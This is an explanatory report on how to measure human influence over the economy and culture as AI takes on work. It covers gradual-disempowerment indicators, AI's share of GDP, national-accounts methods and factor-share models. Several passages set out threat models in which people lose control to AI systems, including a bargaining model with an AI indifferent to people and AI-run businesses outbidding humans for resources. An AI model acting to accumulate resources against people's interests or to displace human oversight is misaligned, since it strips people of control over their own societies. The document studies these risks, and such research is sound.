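# Measuring human influence over the economy and culture as AI takes on more of the work

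## What the indicators are meant to detect

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in its functions. Human influence here means how much people's wants change what a system, such as an economy or a culture, does. Researchers who worry about this loss want statistics that reveal it while people can still respond. Candidates include AI's share of national output, the share of company decisions that AI systems make, and the share of articles, books and music that machines produce. None of these statistics measures influence directly, and most can rise for reasons that have little to do with people losing it.

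*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the hypothesis and proposed a first list of things to measure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, in *Position*.

### Why economies and cultures have served people

Social systems serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. A system that cannot run without people also has to keep them fed, trained and willing to take part, whatever its leaders intend. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment.

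People influence the economy as workers and buyers. Firms pay them because they need the work done, and people steer production by how they spend their wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, workers' spending shrinks with them, and firms have more to gain from serving other firms or the AI systems themselves. People also shape culture, both by making things and by choosing what to pass on. A song or a political idea spreads only if enough people take it up and share it, which somewhat limits how much it can harm them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to content could weaken that limit.

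Human influence can decline without anyone intending it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer maker whose owner would rather keep the staff. A competitor installs robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must automate too or close. In the same article, Jan Kulveit extends the reasoning to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes and to fight. He compares a state that runs on AI to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most people's taxes. The comparison supports at most a tendency, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one.

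The argument is weakest on how far implicit alignment, rather than explicit control such as votes and purchases, has kept the economy serving people. If explicit control is enough by itself, an economy that no longer needs workers could still serve them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues roughly this, saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Others reply that people who own capital would keep their influence through ownership. On voting, Kulveit answers that elections themselves depend on the state's need for its citizens, so explicit control would weaken once that need went away.

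Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, put the role of need into a small bargaining model. People and an AI that cares nothing for them divide one unit of resources. The AI reaches full productivity only if people receive at least a share x̄, enough to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below that share its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level, so θ stands for the AI's independence. Let x_h be the share that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. Some division then leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if, and only if,

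θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter as much (x_h = 0.25), and that sustaining human labour and institutions takes a tenth of the resources (x̄ = 0.10). Exchange can then protect people as long as the AI would reach less than 75% of its full productivity without them. This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, so people still have something to bargain with if a very capable system needs them.

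The condition means only that a good division exists, and the actual bargain may be worse. On Mohseni's illustrative path, exchange stops protecting people before θ reaches its limit, because the AI's bargaining power rises first. In the model, people also have leverage from the losses they can impose on the AI if bargaining fails. The model assumes that both the AI's need for people and their leverage decline as capability grows, but Mohseni allows that AI's dependence on people might not end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

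Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual scenarios. He argues that in the version by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real populations notice what is happening to them, organise and push back. This seems right as a warning against extending a trend line for decades. It is a weaker objection to measurement, since people who mean to resist need to know that something has changed. Jedlička also describes what economists call performativity, in which an index helps to bring about the reality it is supposed to measure. For example, a widely reported figure for AI's share of company decisions might increase that share by persuading slower firms that they have fallen behind.

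### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, which have to be measured with different statistics. In relative disempowerment, people direct a shrinking fraction of the economy but may still grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

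Suppose people direct 90 out of 100 units of spending today, and 300 out of 1,000 after a long boom. Their share has fallen from 90% to 30%, while the amount they direct has more than tripled. An indicator that measures their share would correctly show a steep loss, and one that measures the amount a large gain. The same can happen in culture, where people might produce more than ever and still account for a small part of what circulates.

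### The proposed metrics and the missing yardstick

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking:

- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital
- the fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make
- the scale of AI spending that no person supervises
- the way wealth divides between industries that rely heavily on AI and industries that rely on people

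For culture, they propose:

- the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI
- how common and how deep people's dependence on AI systems, and their relationships with them, become
- changes in how people spend their free time

Their political metrics are the complexity of legislation, AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

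They also admit a difficulty that affects the whole list. Many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they are aligned with people. To say that an economy has drifted from what people want, a researcher needs an independent measure of what they want. The available measures are purchases, votes and survey answers, which all come from inside the systems being studied. If AI shapes people's tastes and opinions, it also changes these measures.

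Every indicator on the list is a proxy for human influence, which nobody can measure directly. To measure it directly, we would have to know whether the economy would have done something different if people had wanted something different, but statistics record only what did happen.

Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (April 2026), found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone, and warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority.

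Another problem is that the easiest metrics to collect mostly measure adoption. As the LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, these metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If every programmer has AI write all the code, adoption is 100% whether the programmers have lost control of their software or are getting far more of what they want built. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the systems.

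### Participation, authority, dependence and welfare

Much of the confusion clears once one asks which of four things an indicator tracks.

| | Question | An indicator that comes near it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Who does the work? | Share of new articles that people wrote |
| Authority | Who decides? | Share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change |
| Dependence | Whom does the system need? | Share of national income that goes to workers |
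| Welfare | How do people fare? | What households can afford to buy |

Suppose a woman has retired from the furniture firm she founded but still owns 70% of it. She does none of the work, but she has a great deal of authority because she picks the managers and they carry out her plans. The workshop would run well for years without her, and her dividends pay for a comfortable life. One of her joiners works full time, and the firm would stop without him and his colleagues, but he decides almost nothing.

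Now suppose the owner lets an AI system draw up each year's plan and signs it without reading it. Her hours, shares and dividends stay the same. She has lost her authority, but neither the payroll nor the accounts show this.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described two similar cases from history in an interview with Wilbin. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. Someone who tracked only land, rank and comfort would have noticed the change late, because these lasted long after the power was gone.

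Welfare is the easiest of the four to mistake for influence, since people who live well tend to assume they are in charge. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper about a person who relies on an AI adviser, separates the two by requiring a measure of power to track the ability to change outcomes, regardless of how valuable the reachable outcomes already are. A well-treated pet, for example, has high welfare but very little power under this definition.

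Falling participation is weak evidence too. People routinely delegate to accountants, surgeons and others, and they remain in charge of their affairs as long as they can object or go elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause catastrophe, says that delegation may reduce meaningful human influence if people become more dependent on the systems and lose the practical means of contesting or replacing them. People's dependence on AI is the reverse of the dependence in the table, and the two can rise or fall separately. An indicator of delegation therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether people could still take the task back.

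### GDP, value added, stocks and flows

Several of the proposed metrics are shares of gross domestic product (GDP). *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines it as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Adding up the value added by every producer gives the same total. Value added is what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers and uses up.

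BEA explains the difference between gross output and value added with a kayak maker. To use invented numbers, a firm that sells kayaks for $500,000 in a year and spends $300,000 on fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy has a gross output of $500,000 and value added of $200,000. That $200,000 might consist of $120,000 in pay, $10,000 in taxes and $70,000 in profit. Adding up every firm's sales would count the fibreglass twice, once when its manufacturer sold it and again in the price of the kayak. BEA avoids this double counting by adding up value added across all industries to get GDP. Countries that value output before taxes and subsidies on products must then add those taxes and subtract those subsidies.

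How national income is split between pay and profit matters as much as its total. The part that goes to one kind of input, such as labour or capital, is called a factor share. The labour share is the part that goes to people for their work.

Statisticians also separate stocks from flows. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the international manual for national accounts, stocks measure economic value at a point in time and flows measure changes in value over a period. The furniture owner's shares are a stock, and her yearly dividends are a flow. The distinction also applies to culture, where the two measures can give very different figures. A website might have 1,000 articles, 50 of them machine-made, and publish 100 more the next month, 40 of them machine-made. The machine-made share of the new articles (the flow) is 40%, while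 the share of all articles on the site (the stock) rises from 5% to about 8%. Flows show a change sooner but fluctuate more.

### Questions to put to any indicator

- **What does it count?** A tally of decisions by AI could include a spam filter's verdict on one email alongside the closure of a factory.
- **Over what total?** AI companies' sales divided by GDP compares gross output with value added and makes the industry look larger than it is.
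- **With what weights?** A page that nobody opens and a page with a million readers count equally in a survey of published text, and very differently in a survey of what people read.
- **From whose data?** Often the only organisation able to see how people use an AI system is the company that sells it.
- **What else could move it?** Workers' share of income can fall because employers gain bargaining power or because the price of oil goes up, with no AI involved.

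## Measuring the AI industry's share of GDP

One of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues proposed is AI's share of GDP, with AI counted as a factor of production beside labour and capital. Statistics offices already divide GDP among industries, but neither the US nor the UK tables have a line for AI. Statisticians know how to build an industry line, but it would measure the value added by companies that make and sell AI, including their employees' salaries, rather than the contribution of AI as a separate factor.

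### Isolating AI production

Like AI, tourism has no line of its own in GDP statistics, because tourists spend their money on airlines, hotels and restaurants, which are separate industries. BEA measures tourism with a satellite account, which regroups existing statistics around one theme and leaves GDP itself unchanged. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls this a thematic account. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of BEA, describes how the agency could build one for AI. It cites existing accounts for the marine economy, which made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which made up 10.0%. Such accounts may overlap, so adding an AI account to the digital one would count AI software twice.

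Measuring the AI industry's share of GDP starts with defining AI. The US Census Bureau's definition covers any system that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and its examples include predictive analytics. Under this broad definition, a bank's old credit-scoring program might count alongside a chatbot. For practical purposes, Highfill and colleagues suggest concentrating on chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research and development (R&D). They say one could also argue for including the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

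The statistician then looks for these products in the supply and use tables, which record who makes, imports and buys each of several thousand kinds of product. No category in the tables holds only AI. There are three categories for powered circular saw blades, but only one for engineering services. The statistician must therefore use other data to estimate the AI portion of each category, and all of the available sources have faults. Chipmakers such as Nvidia publish their revenue, but their reports may not separate US production from foreign. Market-research firms sell estimates of AI revenue. Counts of data scientists and database architects could give an upper limit, since these people also do other work. The US government has surveyed companies about AI research and AI sales, but not consistently since 2019.

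Once the statistician knows the AI portion of sales, they can calculate value added. In AI, value added differs greatly from revenue because producers buy so much from each other. Many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, which own the data centres. Suppose households pay a developer $100 for chatbot subscriptions, the developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company pays $15 for electricity.

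| | Revenue | Purchases | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Cloud company | $60 | $15 | $45 |
| Both together | $160 | $75 | $85 |

The power company adds the remaining $15, and the three amounts of value added total the $100 that households spent. If the developer bought the cloud company and production stayed the same, their combined revenue would drop from $160 to $100, but their combined value added would still be $85.

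If the developer rents another $50 of computing to train a new model, subtracting that cost would reduce its value added to minus $10. National accounts avoid this by treating R&D as investment. They credit the developer with producing an asset for itself, worth at least the $50, which brings its value added back to $40 or more. The same rule applies to AI that a company builds for its own use. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company develops a customer-service system in-house, doing $50 of AI research and then writing $50 of software. All $100 counts as value added in telecommunications, so an estimate covering only technology companies would omit it.

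Adding up the value added by US producers leaves out imports automatically, since a chip made in Taiwan was never part of US output. Most of the public argument about AI and growth has instead started from spending, which means imports have to be subtracted.

### What the statistics offices are building

Countries compile GDP under a shared international manual, the System of National Accounts. According to ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, UK GDP still follows the 2008 edition, which counts software and R&D as assets but does not mention AI. The 2025 edition covers AI, data and cloud computing, and treats data as an asset that people produce and AI as a type of computer software. When countries adopt it, they should be able to report investment in AI software more clearly. Those investment figures would still not measure the value added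 of the AI industry, which also includes chips and computing services.

BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during 2026. He said they would cover AI production through data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other activities. In late November BEA still listed the release as planned for that year. By then it was using the term "SI economy", because President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The figures may therefore appear under either term.

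In the meantime, BEA (2026) has used its existing accounts to examine the growth of "AI-related industries". It is uncertain whether an experimental estimate would become a regular series. The newest satellite account on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023 and covers only the years through 2022.

ONS is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it published its approach to an AI thematic account, which lists relevant product categories but doesn't estimate the total. It names residency and economic ownership among the unsolved problems, meaning which country's GDP should include a model that a US firm owns and runs on British servers. An ONS measure of digital infrastructure already has a related problem. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* reports that the measure misses all spending by property companies that own data centres, because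 ONS classifies those companies under real estate.

### How much AI added to US growth

There was no official figure for AI's contribution to US growth in 2025, and economists' estimates ranged from nearly all of that growth to nearly none. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), traced the high estimates to their sources. Jason Furman of Harvard had said that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of the year. J.P. Morgan credited AI-related capital spending with 1.1 percentage points of GDP growth.

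Later estimates were lower. InfoCom's *Αμφισβητείται η συμβολή της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην αμερικανική οικονομία* (2026), a Greek report from February, describes Goldman Sachs calculations that put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 close to zero. The analyst Joseph Politano put it at 0.2 points. By then, President Trump and his advisers had cited the high early estimates as proof of a historic revival that government should not restrain.

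Imports explain most of the gap. Suppose US companies spend $100bn on data centres in a year, including $75bn on imported equipment. Statisticians record $100bn of investment and subtract $75bn of imports, which leaves $25bn of US production, such as the builders' work and American-made parts. The other $75bn counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the equipment. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure had included, and does not mean that imports harmed the US economy.

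InfoCom reports that about 75% of the cost of AI infrastructure goes on components and chips made in Asia, so three-quarters is a realistic import share. Subtracting that share from J.P. Morgan's 1.1 points leaves a little under 0.3, close to Politano's 0.2. Carpinelli and colleagues did the subtraction with official data on all technology investment and technology imports. It reduced the contribution for the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 point to almost 0.3. Their figures net of imports for the second and third quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.

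Estimates of AI's share of economic growth can differ widely depending on whether they subtract imports. Suppose an economy grows by 2%, and AI investment contributes 1.7 percentage points before subtracting imports but only 0.4 points after. One newspaper could report that AI accounted for 85% of growth and another that it accounted for 20%.

Percentages of growth are a poor way to express AI's contribution to GDP. US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, so AI's "share of growth" in that quarter is meaningless. A contribution of 0.4 percentage points is a fifth of growth when the economy grows at 2%, but less than a tenth at the 4.3% rate reported for the third quarter of 2026 in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth also depends on how much spending changes, not on its level. If the companies in the example spend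 $100bn again the next year, with the same split, they add nothing to growth, even though they build as many data centres as before.

The net figures also have weaknesses. The categories cover far more than AI, including accounting software and office computers. Servers may arrive in one quarter and go into a data centre in the next, which makes the subtraction too large in the first quarter and too small in the second. Carpinelli and colleagues add that official data might understate AI's contribution. Statisticians may mistake servers for supplies that firms use up within the year, and they may not fully record the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

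Besides investment, AI adds to GDP through the computing that data centres sell once they open. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5m to install, according to the Bank of Italy team, and cloud companies charge between $6.6m and $10.1m a year for an equivalent one. If customers pay list prices and demand holds up, a fully used rack would pay for itself within about a year, so sales of AI services might soon add as much to GDP as the building boom. The team also measured value added by industry, which includes these sales. Technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year, though they also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

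Once imports are subtracted, AI was not responsible for nearly all US growth in 2025. Data-centre investment alone contributed a few tenths of a percentage point, which could be called "close to zero", but that figure leaves out AI services.

The gross figure is still useful for studying influence, because it is the better guide to how many resources AI companies command. The companies in the example decided what $100bn would buy, and factories in Asia and builders in the United States worked to their orders. Net spending is the better guide to how much of the production takes place in the United States.

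### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), finished in May, is the most complete attempt to size the whole sector. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this study in other roles.) The paper treats all US data centres and AI laboratories as if they stood on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it brings in.

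Few AI companies publish the necessary accounts, so Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They use these projections and the mix of installed chips to estimate how many hours each type of chip ran. Multiplying the hours by the market rental rate for each type gives $219bn of AI computing in 2025. They assume that half of this went on training and research and half on inference, which means running finished models to answer requests.

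| Component | 2025, $bn | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research computing | +109.6 | Half of all AI computing, at rental prices |
| Sales of AI services | +164.4 | 1.5 times the value of the other half |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 | 10% of the value of inference computing |
| Electricity | −11.9 | Power used, at industrial prices |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 | A fixed number of staff for the rack space |
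| **AI GDP** | **250.7** | |

Chips do not appear in the table. The island imports them and installs them as investment, and the two entries cancel out.

AI GDP was about $250bn in 2025, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines. US GDP that year was $31.4 trillion, according to Origo's *Kívülről fújjuk, hogy az Egyesült Államok a világ legnagyobb gazdasága* (2026), a Hungarian news report that credits BEA for its data. AI GDP was equal to about 0.8% of that. It grew sixfold in two years, from $42bn in 2023.

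The $250bn estimate depends on several guesses. The split between training and inference matters little. If inference had taken 70% of the computing, the same method would give $268bn. The markup of 1.5 matters more. A markup of 1.2 would lower the total to about $218bn, and a markup of 2 would raise it to about $306bn. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the $250bn as AI bought and sold in the market, and therefore clearly part of GDP. This is slightly overstated, because Korinek and McKelvey also assign a rent to computing that nobody sells, such as the computing behind free chatbots.

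Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP also differs from ordinary value added because it excludes the pay of the people who run the data centres and services, which a conventional satellite account would include. This brings it closer to what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, a return to AI that excludes people's work. But the remainder goes to the owners of the chips and models, and much of it has to pay for replacing chips that soon become obsolete.

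### Nominal and quality-adjusted growth

Korinek and McKelvey's most quoted result is the growth rate of AI GDP. In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in each of 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for quality, they estimate that it grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025.

The adjustment follows ordinary practice. When a computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians count this as a halving of the price and a doubling of output. For AI, Korinek and McKelvey used the cheapest available price for a model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price of processing a given amount of text at a fixed level fell by about 97% a year, to one thirty-fifth. Models were also giving answers about 2.2 times longer each year, and dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves a sixteenfold fall in the effective price. Spending on inference, meanwhile, rose about 2.4 times. A customer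 who spends 2.4 times as much at a sixteenth of the price gets about 39 times the output:

2.4 × 16 ≈ 39.

Training efficiency improved more slowly, by a factor of about three a year, which brings the combined figure down.

Compounding over two years puts AI GDP for 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, almost the same as the GDP of the United States. That is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost in 2023, when people would have bought far less of it. They bought as much as they did because it had become cheap, and they used a lot of it for things that were not worth much to them. The figure therefore does not mean that AI made up all, or even half, of the economy.

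Test scores are also an uncertain guide to value. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this and add that people often use more powerful models than they need for simple tasks. They calculate that the measured improvement would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into the goods and services that people finally buy. They offer this as an upper bound, and there is no sign in the official growth figures that the actual contribution came near it.

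AI's nominal share of GDP is more useful for questions about influence than a quality-adjusted measure. People and firms can't spend the same money on something else, so the nominal share shows how far AI competes with other uses of the economy's resources. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, the quality-adjusted output of computer chips grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

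The quality-adjusted figure is more useful as a warning of what might come. Korinek and McKelvey argue that better chips made workers more productive, so the gains were limited by what people could do with them. AI might instead replace the workers. Its price would then depend less on what last year's model cost and more on what a person would charge for the same job. If AI prices therefore stopped falling while capacity kept growing, the nominal share could rise quickly after years of being small. This is conjecture, and it depends on AI becoming a close substitute for people across much of the economy, but it is a good reason to keep both the nominal and quality-adjusted series.

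### Company revenue as a rough guide

Until BEA publishes its estimate, the most up-to-date numbers are the revenues of AI companies. These usually reach the press as run rates, which take a recent period's revenue and scale it up to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are privately held and do not make their financial results public, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, so outsiders can hardly check the figures. Suppose, to show the method, that the two companies' run rates came to $100bn in total. Set against US GDP in 2025, this gives

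$100bn ÷ $31,400bn ≈ 0.3%.

A run rate is unreliable even as a measure of revenue, because it projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. A company that took in $5bn in its best month has a run rate of $60bn based on that month, even if it took in only $40bn over the past year.

The ratio is not a share of GDP because its numerator is revenue rather than value added. Both companies spend heavily on cloud computing, which counts as the cloud providers' output. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) reports that British AI companies had revenue of £23.9bn and value added of £11.8bn, about half. The same proportion would roughly halve the ratio in the example, though there is little reason to expect OpenAI to resemble the average of 5,800 British firms.

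The ratio also compares worldwide revenue with US GDP. Sales to foreign customers count in US GDP if the work takes place in the United States, but computing in a data centre abroad counts in the host country's GDP. The ratio covers only two companies, so it omits Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and everyone who builds products on other companies' models. It is best used to track the direction of change, and only when the revenue figures come from the same source and use the same definition.

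### AI inside other industries

Even a perfect satellite account would measure only the making and selling of AI. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The accounts credit the AI company with $25 of value added and the software company with $75. If the tool made the programmers twice as productive, the gain would appear in the software company's profits, where nobody could separate it from the effects of good management or a client's willingness to pay more.

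The AI industry's share of GDP can grow quickly while AI changes little in the rest of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that developers of AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

People can also lose influence while the AI industry's share of GDP barely changes, which is the more worrying case for anyone watching for such a loss. Suppose firms pay bookkeepers $50bn a year, and AI takes over all of the work for $2bn. The AI industry's revenue rises by only $2bn, although people no longer do work that they were paid $50bn for. Or suppose the code generator used to suggest single lines, which a programmer accepted or rejected, and now writes whole programs that nobody reads before delivery.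 If the licence still costs $25 and the program still sells for $100, the AI industry's share of GDP does not change.

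## Measuring AI's share of income as a factor of production

The AI share that Kulveit and colleagues proposed is a factor share, so it has to include AI's contribution to production in every industry, not just the AI industry.

AI doesn't fit neatly under labour or capital. The theoretical paper *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls it "artificial labour" because it does tasks that would otherwise need a worker, yet people can own, copy and accumulate it as they do machines. The paper counts AI's income separately from wages and the return on physical capital. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) also proposes a new factor of production, "digital labor", mainly to help business leaders measure what it contributes. In both cases, "AI's income" is shorthand for money that goes to the people and companies that own the chips and models.

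### The task-based model

Most economists who study automation divide production into tasks. To settle a claim, for example, an insurer has to read the form, inspect the damage, decide what to pay and deal with an upset customer. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, depending on which does it more cheaply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

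X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is computing, and α is the computing it takes to match one unit of human labour. If α is 1,000, five people and 3,000 units of computing do the work of eight people. If α is infinite, only people can do the task.

In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the value of the extra output from one more unit. A clerk who adds $200 a day to an insurer's income earns about $200 a day, because a rival would hire her away if the insurer paid much less. A factor's share of income is its price times the quantity in use, divided by total income. A unit of computing costs the same whichever task it is used for. If computing becomes so plentiful that an extra unit adds little, all of it becomes cheap, including the computing used for indispensable tasks.

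### What counts as AI's income

AI's income could include payments for computing, licence fees and the extra profits of firms that use AI, as long as computing already covered by a licence fee isn't counted twice. Suppose an insurer pays a developer $100 for claims software. If the developer and its data centre spend $30 on staff and electricity, $70 remains for the owners of the chips and models.

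The insurer's profit may also have risen by $40 because it needs fewer clerks. In the model, competition would soon force the insurer to pass this gain on to customers as lower premiums. Until then, nobody can easily tell how much of the $40 is due to AI, so AI's income is somewhere between $70 and $110.

National accounts also put some of this income in the wrong industry, as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in their preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?* If the insurer bought its own AI system, the accounts would record an asset that earns a return in the insurance industry. If it rents the same system through the cloud, they record an ordinary purchase, like stationery. Insurance then seems to use no AI, and the software industry seems to earn more from its own use of AI than it does. These errors roughly cancel in the national total unless AI providers charge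 well above cost, but anyone studying how far AI has replaced people in insurance needs to add the rental payments back.

The 2025 edition of the international accounting manual should correct part of this. It treats a software licence that lasts a year or more as the customer's asset, and some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as leases. Pay-per-use access, which Bontadini and colleagues describe as the main way firms buy AI, still counts as an ordinary purchase.

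### How the elasticity of substitution sets AI's share

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Below 1, the inputs are complements, like a camera and a photographer. Above 1, they are substitutes, like two brands of petrol. Economists often assume that σ stays constant, which gives the production function

Y = [aM^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

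Here Y is output, M is the amount of AI, L is human labour and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Physical capital is left aside for simplicity. If each input earns its marginal product, AI's share of income is

s = aM^ρ / [aM^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ].

With equal weights and one unit each of AI and human labour, AI's share of income is 50% at any elasticity of substitution (σ). If the amount of AI rises to nine units while human labour stays at one, AI's share depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and AI's share falls to (1/9)/(1/9 + 1), or 10%. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and AI's share rises to √9/(√9 + 1), or 75%.

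| | AI's share | Total income | AI's income | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nine times the AI, σ = 0.5 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Nine times the AI, σ = 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Nine times the AI, σ = 2 | 75% | 4.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, if AI supplies nine of every ten units of work, it earns a tenth of the income. It also earns less in total than it would if there were a ninth as much of it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates why this can happen. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A low factor share is therefore not evidence that AI does little of the work.

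At an elasticity of 2, people's share of income halves even though their income doubles. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI in an ageing economy, finds the same threshold, with more AI lowering labour's share if and only if the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds 1. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, wages rise while labour's share falls.

The calculation so far assumes that AI stays in the same tasks. Bontadini and colleagues also set out a version in which the weights depend on how many tasks AI and labour each perform. With σ = 0.5 and nine units of AI again, suppose AI spreads from half of the tasks to nine-tenths of them. One unit of labour covers the remaining tenth, so every task gets the same amount of input. AI then earns 90% of income. Total income is five times what it was at the start, but people's income has not changed.

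The same ninefold increase in AI can thus result in an income share of 10% or 90%. When tasks are complements, AI's share rises as it takes over new tasks and falls as it becomes more plentiful in the tasks it already does. These effects can offset each other, so AI's share could stay flat even when both are large.

Evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Bontadini and colleagues estimated it from nine industries in 12 countries, using data for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They found an elasticity of 0.54 between labour and all capital, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they simulated a 10% yearly fall in the price of computers, software and communications equipment, the share of costs going to them disappeared within 30 years and labour's share rose.

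These estimates are a weak guide to AI. They come from years when software mostly helped people do their jobs, and the misplaced cloud payments bias them downwards. They also mix substitution within a task with substitution between tasks. Software might completely replace the people who code a video game, for example, but be no use for the acting that the game also needs. Bontadini and colleagues accept that AI could change how firms combine tasks and push the elasticity above 1, which would reverse their result.

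### Price, replacement cost and withdrawal

Suppose AI does a job that used to take 1,000 hours of human work at $50 an hour, using $500 of computing. There are at least three ways to value what it did:

- **Price paid:** $500. This is the value that enters AI's factor share.
- **Replacement cost:** $50,000, the cost of having people do the same job.
- **Withdrawal loss:** what would be lost if the AI were no longer available. This could be almost anything.

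If people can take the job back at once, withdrawing the AI costs the firm an extra $49,500 and takes 1,000 hours of their time from other work. If the job is summarising old customer calls and is worth only $2,000 to the firm, the firm drops it and loses that much output. If the job is sending out invoices and nobody left at the firm knows how to do it, the firm might be unable to collect millions of dollars.

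Replacement cost helps measure participation, meaning who does the work. If a firm has ten jobs that people would each be paid $50,000 to do, and it gives nine to AI, it might pay $4,500 for computing and $50,000 to the people who do the tenth. AI's share is then about 8% by price, but 90% by replacement cost, because people would have been paid $450,000 for the nine jobs. The 90% figure describes who does the work much better.

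Withdrawal loss shows how much the firm depends on AI or on people. If the firm can't sell anything until all ten jobs are finished, it loses all of its output without the AI and all of it without the people. These losses add up to 200% of output, so they can't be read as shares. Withdrawing the AI shows how much the firm needs AI, but finding out whether it still needs people means asking what would happen if they left. Restrepo ends his chapter by applying this test to the whole economy. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world where AI can do all essential work, nobody would miss us.

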